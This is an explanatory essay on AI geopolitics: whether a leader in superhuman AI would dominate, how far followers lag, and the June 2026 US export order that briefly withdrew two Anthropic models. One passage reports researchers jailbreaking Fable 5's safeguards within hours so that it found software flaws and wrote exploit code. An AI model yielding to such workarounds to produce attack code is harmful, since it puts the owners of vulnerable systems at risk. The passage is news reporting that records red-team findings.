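# Would a state that controls superhuman AI dominate everyone else, and must other states build their own?

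## The argument, its terms and who has frontier AI today

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time and the capacity to build them. Only a handful of companies have that capacity, and nearly all are in the United States or China. A recurring argument in AI policy is that a state far ahead of the rest in AI would draw money and power away from other countries and use its advantage against rivals and its own people. On this view, every other government would have to build comparable AI or lose control of its own affairs.

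Much of the concern is about superhuman AI, or superintelligence, which does not exist yet. It would outperform the best humans at nearly all mental work, including research, strategy and persuasion. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Adam Segal notes that many leaders of AI companies expect models to keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, though other researchers are more sceptical.

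An AI model consists largely of parameters, an enormous set of numbers that a developer adjusts by training the model on data. Training and using a model both take compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Most leading developers keep their parameters secret and sell access over the internet, so they can refuse or withdraw that access. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

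### The six premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion. Numbering all six in one list helps because people dispute the conclusion as often as the premises.

1. One state gains a large lead in AI over all others.
2. The lead turns into income, and the state draws much of that income from other countries.
3. The lead turns into military superiority.
4. The holder (the state, or the group in command of it, that controls the most capable AI) uses its advantage against other states.
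5. The holder uses its advantage against its own people.
6. Therefore a state must have comparable AI of its own.

Premises 2 to 5 are about what would follow from a lead, so they could all be true even if nobody ever gains one. Premise 1 would fail if, for instance, two or three states reached superhuman AI within weeks of each other.

A state could also lead in AI and earn little from it. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* argues that the United States and China are ahead in frontier models but will not necessarily gain the most economically, because growth also depends on how widely a country's firms and workers adopt the technology. Premise 3 might still hold, since an army can use a model that makes its developer no money. Premise 2 could also hold without premise 3. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition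 to advanced AI, describes how a leading country could become dominant through economic growth, without acting aggressively or breaking international norms. Premise 2 would then be true in an extreme form. But a rival with nuclear missiles on submarines might still be able to retaliate against any attack, and in that respect premise 3 would be false.

Premises 4 and 5 are about how a state would behave. A government that could coerce its neighbours might hold back because its allies, courts or voters object, or because it has nothing to gain. A ruling group might use AI to watch and control its own citizens but leave other countries alone. A state could also bully foreigners and still hold free elections at home.

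Even someone who accepts the first five premises can reject the sixth. A trailing state, meaning one whose own AI is well behind the holder's, might be unable to afford comparable AI, or might expect better protection from an alliance or from controlling a component that the holder needs. How close its AI must come to the holder's also depends on its goals. A country that hopes to sell AI services abroad may need models as good as the best, but one that only wants to deter an attack could perhaps manage with less. Premise 5 gives foreign governments no direct reason to build their own AI. If a state builds superhuman AI because of premise 6, it becomes a possible holder itself, and its own citizens would then face the danger that premise 5 describes.

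In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. In the definition that Forethought quotes, an actor has one when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". These advantages can be economic as well as military, and a state might have them and never use them. The six premises do not require a lead that large. With a much smaller one, a state could extract favourable trade terms from a weaker country or interfere in its politics.

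Both leaders and followers find support in these premises. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) urge democracies to stay ahead. If authoritarian powers took the lead, they write, those powers could reshape the world order through "repression at home and military dominance abroad". This is premises 3, 4 and 5 with an authoritarian state as the holder. (They want democracies to improve their relative position and see no need for the whole build-out to go faster.) For middle powers, countries such as Germany, Japan or Canada that have wealth and industry but no frontier AI developer, the same reasoning is a case for building their own AI. Segal describes a group of such countries, along with India and the Gulf states, that hope to gain an edge in some part of the AI supply chain and so depend less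 on Washington and Beijing. Each side's efforts can then confirm the other's fears, because a follower sees the leader's spending as a sign that premise 1 is coming true and the leader sees the follower's programme as a reason to hurry.

### Two senses of "matching"

The claim that a state must match the frontier may mean that the country has to keep up with foreign powers, or that its government has to keep up with domestic AI companies. A country can do one without the other.

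No other country is ahead of the United States in AI, but private companies hold the ability to build frontier models and most of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024. He thinks the leading developers understand the technology better than their regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch the government unprepared. China's developers trail the American ones, but Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party controls them.

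The distinction matters for the premises because "holder" covers any group in command of a state, which need not be the elected government. Forethought judges a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds the possibility "strikingly plausible".

### Which companies and countries lead

Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", with the United States and China dominant, and names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. In December 2026 those three American companies have the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers come next. Ahmed (2026) warned in a late-November news analysis, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that their lag could reach nine months. The commercial gap is wider. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its regularly updated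 *Geopolitics of AI* that the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. No other country has a developer at the frontier.

| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | about 18% (remainder) | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 (Europe) | Segal |
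| Private AI investment, 2024 | over $109 billion | $9.3 billion | $4.5 billion (UK) | CFR |
| Employer of the world's top AI researchers | 32% | 37% | about 31% (remainder) | CFR |

The investment figures leave out state money, which plays a much larger role in China. CFR cites an estimate that the Chinese government spent $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. The models in the second row date from 2024, which is old for this field.

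### How the world's compute divides

The compute shares come from Epoch AI, which published them on 27 October 2026. The group works mainly from customs records, which is feasible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. The American share has been rising. It was 78 percent for the first half of 2026 alone, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. According to the same report, figures for China differ because some count chips and others measure computing power. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but closer to 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models, partly as a result of US export controls.

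Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in AI chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China.

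Most other countries have little AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at less than 5 percent. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly reported large, operational concentrations of AI chips when the paper came out in June 2026.

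These shares show where the chips are. Sorting them by owner gives a different picture, which bears on whether governments can keep up with domestic companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google alone holds about a quarter. Owning compute does not make a company a frontier developer, however. Epoch AI pointed out in 2026 that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the top developers, although Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole.

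The total is also growing quickly, so a constant share means a rapidly rising amount. Epoch AI's Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### How fast capability is growing

The most widely cited measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

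Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they would grow about tenfold in a year. The longest horizon among public models was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its previous set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

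At this rate of growth, a follower that stays nine months behind the leader will always have models with a time horizon between a sixth and a fifth as long as the leader's.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against concluding that AI with a long horizon can do any job of that length. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, who lacks a regular employee's background knowledge, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. Models do less well on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical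 arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on work that is hard to score.

Public models are an incomplete guide to the frontier, since the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data and staff interviews to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the difference. If AI's contribution to AI research became strong enough, it would lead to what writers on AI call an intelligence explosion,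 in which AI makes rapid progress by doing the research that improves AI. Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to move faster.

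## The case that a state needs its own frontier AI

Most countries get their best AI from American companies, which can withdraw it. People who want their own governments to build a frontier model argue that this is too risky, because they would come to depend on AI for their economy and defence while a foreign government decided whether they could keep using it.

### Leicht's two conditions

The most complete version of this case comes from Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, writes about AI policy and the problems it poses for middle powers. He asks readers to suppose two things:

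1. The best AI systems are so superior that whoever has them gains a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. No ally can rely on the United States for access to them.

If both are true, he writes, "you either own a frontier system yourself, or you are at the mercy" of the owners, and a reasonable country will build one whatever it costs. Leicht says nobody contests this reasoning. Critics, including Leicht himself, doubt one or the other of the conditions.

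The first condition requires more than a steady supply of better models. Being a few months behind must also do a country serious harm. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026), Leicht begins with a case in which it would not. Suppose American firms use AI to discover a new material and European firms find it a few months later. If a product takes 24 months to leave the production line anyway, the delay hardly matters. It matters more as production speeds up. The American firm could patent the discovery first. It could also build a product, test it, feed the results back into its AI and start on the next version while its European rival was still working on the first. So the condition depends on how fast an economy can put new ideas to use, as well as on the quality of the models. Leicht thinks that a lead in cybersecurity alone, the field where the newest models already stand out, would have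 a limited effect. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the military argument for such a lead at greater length.)

The second condition could hold even if the United States were not hostile to its allies. It requires only that no contract, shared interest or threat of retaliation can stop an American government from cutting them off. Leicht believes this is close to true of the current administration. He thinks it acts on personal loyalties and domestic concerns with little regard for the long run, and that Congress is too paralysed to restrain it. The customer must also have no other seller. Chinese models are the obvious alternative, but Leicht notes that many people distrust them.

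If only the first condition holds, a country can buy frontier AI from a supplier it trusts. If only the second holds, it need only rely on a fast follower, a developer that stays some months behind the best. Chinese companies and France's Mistral have tried to be fast followers, with varying success.

Leicht thinks a fast follower would be little help to a country facing both conditions at once. The best models would then be open only to the US government and a few favoured buyers, so followers could no longer study them or distil them (train a cheaper model on their outputs). The leading companies would meanwhile pull further ahead by using their unreleased models to write code and do research. Developers have already begun to guard against distillation. One example is Fable 5, the Anthropic model at the centre of the June dispute described below. It slowed itself down when users repeatedly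 tried to train a "student model" on it, according to *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique.

Leicht does not recommend building a frontier model now. He would rather see middle powers negotiate access, adopt AI effectively and specialise in things that American developers need. He admits that these are all bets on American good sense or on the technology spreading. If a country wants certainty, he told Reed, "you do need your own AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years and doubts that any treasury would pay its share. He expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others as proof that the plan would never work.

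Even if both conditions hold, Leicht proposes a coalition rather than a separate model for each state, because no middle power could pay for one alone or resist American pressure alone. The coalition would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia and stay open to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Each member would depend on its partners, and the United States would have good reason to tempt one of them away with a better offer. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in a form that they cannot easily take back. This narrows premise 6 to the claim that a state needs a secure share in a frontier developer. The coalition would also have to start by buying American chips, so an unreliable United States would threaten the project as well as the access it was meant to replace.

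### Sovereignty and vassalage

French President Emmanuel Macron has argued the case on the grounds of a country's standing. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 he called AI a question of sovereignty, and he later remarked that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", as the British research institute Chatham House reports. A medieval vassal held land from a lord in return for service, and even if he lived well, he could not easily refuse what the lord asked. If the comparison is right, cheap and excellent American models would not be enough for Europe. Macron made the comparison again in Berlin that November, according to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025), saying that Europe wanted to design its own systems and did not want to be a client of American or Chinese providers.

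Introducing the Leicht interview, Reed asks whether a country without frontier AI could still count as sovereign, and imagines the dominant power demanding land, a military base or a natural resource from it. Suppose the country's hospitals, companies and armed forces all run on the dominant power's AI. The country would be sovereign only in name, because its government could legally refuse but would probably agree if losing the AI would hurt more than meeting the demand. The dominant power might not even have to threaten to cut off access.

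This argument does not need Leicht's second condition, because a holder that never breaks a contract could still demand territory or obedience in return for access. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, has described both dangers. According to *La présidente de la BCE, Christine Lagarde, met en garde*, she wants Europe to develop AI itself because a foreign supplier could suddenly remove access or change the terms of use.

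The argument assumes that the customer has nothing the holder badly wants. In Reed's summary, a country could do little about such demands "without economic leverage", which implies that a country with enough leverage could refuse them. Chatham House concludes that full self-sufficiency in AI is impossible even for the United States and China, because the supply chains are too interconnected. If sovereignty required complete independence, no state would be sovereign, so the vassalage argument has to be about one-sided dependence, in which the holder can cut off its customer with little harm to itself. A national frontier model is one way to correct that imbalance, but anyone who says a state must build one also has to explain why controlling some other part of the supply chain would not be enough.

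### The export order of June 2026

Leicht published his essay just after the US government barred foreigners from two frontier models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they shared one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, with strong safeguards that blocked requests to find or exploit such flaws.

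Researchers soon found jailbreaks, or ways round those safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that a team at Britain's AI Security Institute announced on the day of the release that it had developed one within a few hours. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, SiliconANGLE reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined.

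Anthropic received the order on 12 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department's export control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

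The letter cited national security but did not give specifics. Anthropic understood that the jailbreak was the reason. It replied that the technique was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem. Its later tests did find that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

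Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers suspected the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk the following month. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the administration, could not tell whether the new order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the best American models from Britain. Leicht thinks that officials were worried about domestic cybersecurity and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. He also thinks that nobody in Washington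 seriously considered the effect on allies.

The European Commission responded mildly. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, agreed that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but said precautions should not discriminate against partners. In Britain the MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, though he did not think the order was a mistake. He said sovereignty had become "more about code than cannons". The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau described the order as a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral. A parliamentary question published by France's Assemblée nationale (2026) described AI as a weapon and the order as part of a strategy of domination.

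On the Tuesday after the shutdown, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, promised another €655 million of public investment in home-grown AI, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*. The French and German economy and digital ministers opened the VivaTech trade fair in Paris with a joint call for technological sovereignty. They also relaunched a Franco-German forum whose tasks include listing local alternatives to foreign digital services, according to The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From VivaTech 2026* (2026).

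Washington eased the restrictions in two steps. On Friday 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained off. That same day OpenAI said it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, only as a preview for government-approved partners, with wider access to follow in the coming weeks. It did so at the administration's request, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). A foreign customer that had spread its risk across both American companies would have had access to neither one's newest model.

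The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

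The episode is much better evidence for Leicht's second condition than for his first. Foreign customers lost the models without warning because of a dispute they had no part in, and the power to cut them off again remains. But they could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' public models. For nearly three weeks they had to use the next-best AI instead of the best, and so did most of Anthropic's American customers. The episode was too short and mild to show whether a lasting gap would give the holder a decisive advantage.

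The order still changed the politics. On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced a new European research venture in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The next day Macron told a Paris conference that Europe had no choice but to take part in the AI contest if it did not want merely to consume American or Chinese technology, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix.

### The leader's version

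Americans use similar reasoning to argue for staying ahead. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, four weeks before the order, urges the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic puts the present American lead at several months or more. At the growth rate that METR reports, a 12-month lead would mean time horizons about ten times as long as the rival's, and a 24-month lead would make them about a hundred times as long.

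The paper gives three main reasons for wanting such a gap. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that need. An army could field a new AI capability within weeks, so whoever developed it first would have a real head start. And if Chinese and American companies were evenly matched, both would feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly.

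Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, closed the loophole that lets Chinese companies use restricted chips in foreign data centres, and curbed distillation. American models have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months, which gives the United States a strong deterrent against aggression and more leverage over China on trade and AI safety. In the second, the United States has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than its rivals do, its hackers get deeper into critical infrastructure abroad, and its cheap models and data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it proposes, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors and promote American AI exports.

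The paper refers to a lead for "democracies", but in its good scenario every frontier developer is based in the United States. Other democracies share the benefits as allies and customers. They would be safer from China but would still depend on Washington, which is what worries Leicht and Macron. The paper does not discuss what happens if the American government withholds a model from them, as it did in June.

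The bad scenario in Anthropic's paper also counts against the claim that only the very best AI matters. In that scenario, China trails by a few months, but democracies "enjoy no security advantages" over it because China puts its slightly weaker models to better use. A fast follower could then be a serious power, contrary to what Leicht expects if both his conditions hold. The two accounts differ partly because they assume different levels of access. In Anthropic's scenario, Chinese companies stay close by distilling American models and using American chips, while Leicht imagines a frontier so tightly closed that followers can no longer copy it.

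## The case that the advantage will spread before it dominates

A lead in AI is worth having only if the leader can use it before others catch up. Sceptics of premises 1 to 3 point out that followers have reproduced the best models within months, while economies and armies have usually needed years to make good use of a new technology. If both patterns continue, the leader's rivals will have similar AI long before the leader has gained much from its own.

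### Ding on how great powers rise

The historical part of this case comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, through their economies has helped countries overtake others more than dominating a new industry has. The usual explanation is that the winner invents something first and profits from dominating the industry that grows up around it. General-purpose technologies keep improving, are used in nearly every industry and prompt further inventions there. Ding thinks their benefits take decades to arrive and go mainly to the country that spreads them most widely. Spreading them requires what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional bodies that produce large numbers of competent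 engineers.

One of his cases is the rise of the United States, which overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy between 1870 and 1914. German companies dominated synthetic dyes, the most scientifically advanced industry of the time, so Germany should have done better than either country if inventing first were decisive. But advances in chemistry did little for most other industries until later.

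The American advantage was in machine tools and interchangeable parts. Craftsmen had filed each part by hand until it fitted. American factories used specialised machines to cut metal so precisely that any copy of a part would fit any copy of the product. Government armouries developed the method for guns, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars adopted it. Colleges founded with federal land grants trained many mechanical engineers, and manufacturers adopted standard screw sizes. None of this was secret, and the British government bought American machines for a rifle factory in the 1850s, but British industry was slower to use the method elsewhere.

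Applied to AI, the theory implies that a country with slightly worse models could gain more than the leader by using them more widely. Countries that lead in inventing AI do not necessarily lead in using it. CFR cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3 percent of people in the countries studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the heaviest users, and the United States came 24th. CFR also cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms from late 2025, in which 27 percent did not yet use AI and only 7 percent used it significantly. The barrier firms named most often was a lack of AI skills, as Ding would expect.

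Ding's theory is a better argument against the importance of inventing first than against dominance itself. The United States did become dominant, and one country could lead in both inventing AI and spreading it through its economy. Countries with similar models could also end up with different economies. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND analysis, points out that a leader could reinvest its AI income in more compute even while the technology spreads freely. Sufficiently capable AI could also do much of the work of its own adoption, such as training workers and redesigning factories, which the machine tools in Ding's historical examples could not do.

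### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite Ding in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

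They reach that timescale by separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in the law journal Jotwell, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each step has its own speed limit, and a better model directly speeds up only the first. Electricity took nearly 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it.

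Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A model might devise an excellent military plan, but an army still needs ships, fuel, trained crews and commanders willing to follow the plan. Some tasks may also have limits that intelligence cannot overcome. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, even a very large lead in models would give a state only a modest lead in what premises 2 and 3 describe.

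Their position in 2026 is more conditional. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. This exception matters here because an intelligence explosion is one of the main ways a state might gain the lead that premise 1 describes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, but they still think that people and organisations will change more slowly. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years, though they add that governments could reform the trials.

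Some researchers doubt that AI self-improvement is close. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But an AI that cannot yet write an acceptable paper alone may still help its developer pull ahead, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests.

Critics also dispute the historical comparison. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. A technology that will eventually transform everything might also start slowly, so low adoption in 2025 fits both views. The argument from slow adoption is also weakest in cybersecurity. A drug needs trials and a new material needs a factory, but software that finds a flaw in an enemy's network is useful the same day.

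### How far behind the followers are

The best-known followers are Chinese developers, most of which publish their models' parameters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a public proprietary model first matched its score. On 3 December, the most capable open-weight model on the index he used was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. The lag grows each day without a better open-weight release, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

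Other measures show longer lags. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai, with earlier closed models on cybersecurity alone.

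| Follower | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | General index, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | General index, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
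| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro appeared to be two months behind instead of eight. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, it scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the questions may end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, likewise found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

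A model with a good overall score can also be weak in a field that matters for national power. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that the company published. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model had reset the race overnight. A week later, the British and American governments' testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so about 20 times. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers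 would not have had access to all of that ability.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses one general index, shows the lag falling from almost ten months in December 2024 to two to three and a half months by June 2026. But Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind and catching up, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Ahmed expects Chinese developers to fall further behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

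Extending a trend line has not reliably predicted when open models will catch up with the frontier. In mid-2026 the software company Doubleword tried this, partly as a joke, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). The trend line for the lag on one benchmark reached zero on that date, although the average lag across 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

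### How followers stay close

Developers call the stronger model in distillation the "teacher" and the one they train on its outputs the "student". A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next piece a probability. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. A company that buys access to a rival's model usually sees only the finished text, so it works from that:

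1. It writes many thousands of prompts in the fields where it wants to improve.
2. It sends them to the teacher and collects the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the mathematics.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to make the remaining answers more probable.

The last step minimises the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer *y* after prompt *x*. The penalty is large when that probability is low.

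This saves money because the student does not have to discover the solutions. Without a teacher, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and training rewards the attempts that succeed. On hard problems most attempts fail, and every attempt uses compute. DeepSeek compared the two methods in January 2025. It used its R1 model to help prepare about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than one of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

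The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may explain Kimi K3's poor results in cybersecurity. That is plausible, because American developers block many requests for attack code and so leave followers few examples to learn from.

Followers also learn from published research, and knowing that something works can save them from dead ends. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024 and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later and published its method, so other developers could use it. Engineers who change jobs carry knowledge that never appears in papers. Stealing a model's parameters could remove the lag in one step, since they are a complete copy of the model, though the thief would still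 need enough compute to run it.

### What could lengthen the lag

All of the lags above compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that appears three months behind is really six months behind. (Followers have unreleased models too, so the true difference could be smaller.)

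*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes four possible futures. In one, progress depends on huge amounts of compute, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and the leading companies learn to prevent distillation and protect their methods. Washington then restricts access to the best models, as it did briefly in June 2026, and the gap between American and Chinese AI grows quickly. The technology spreads much more easily in some of the other futures.

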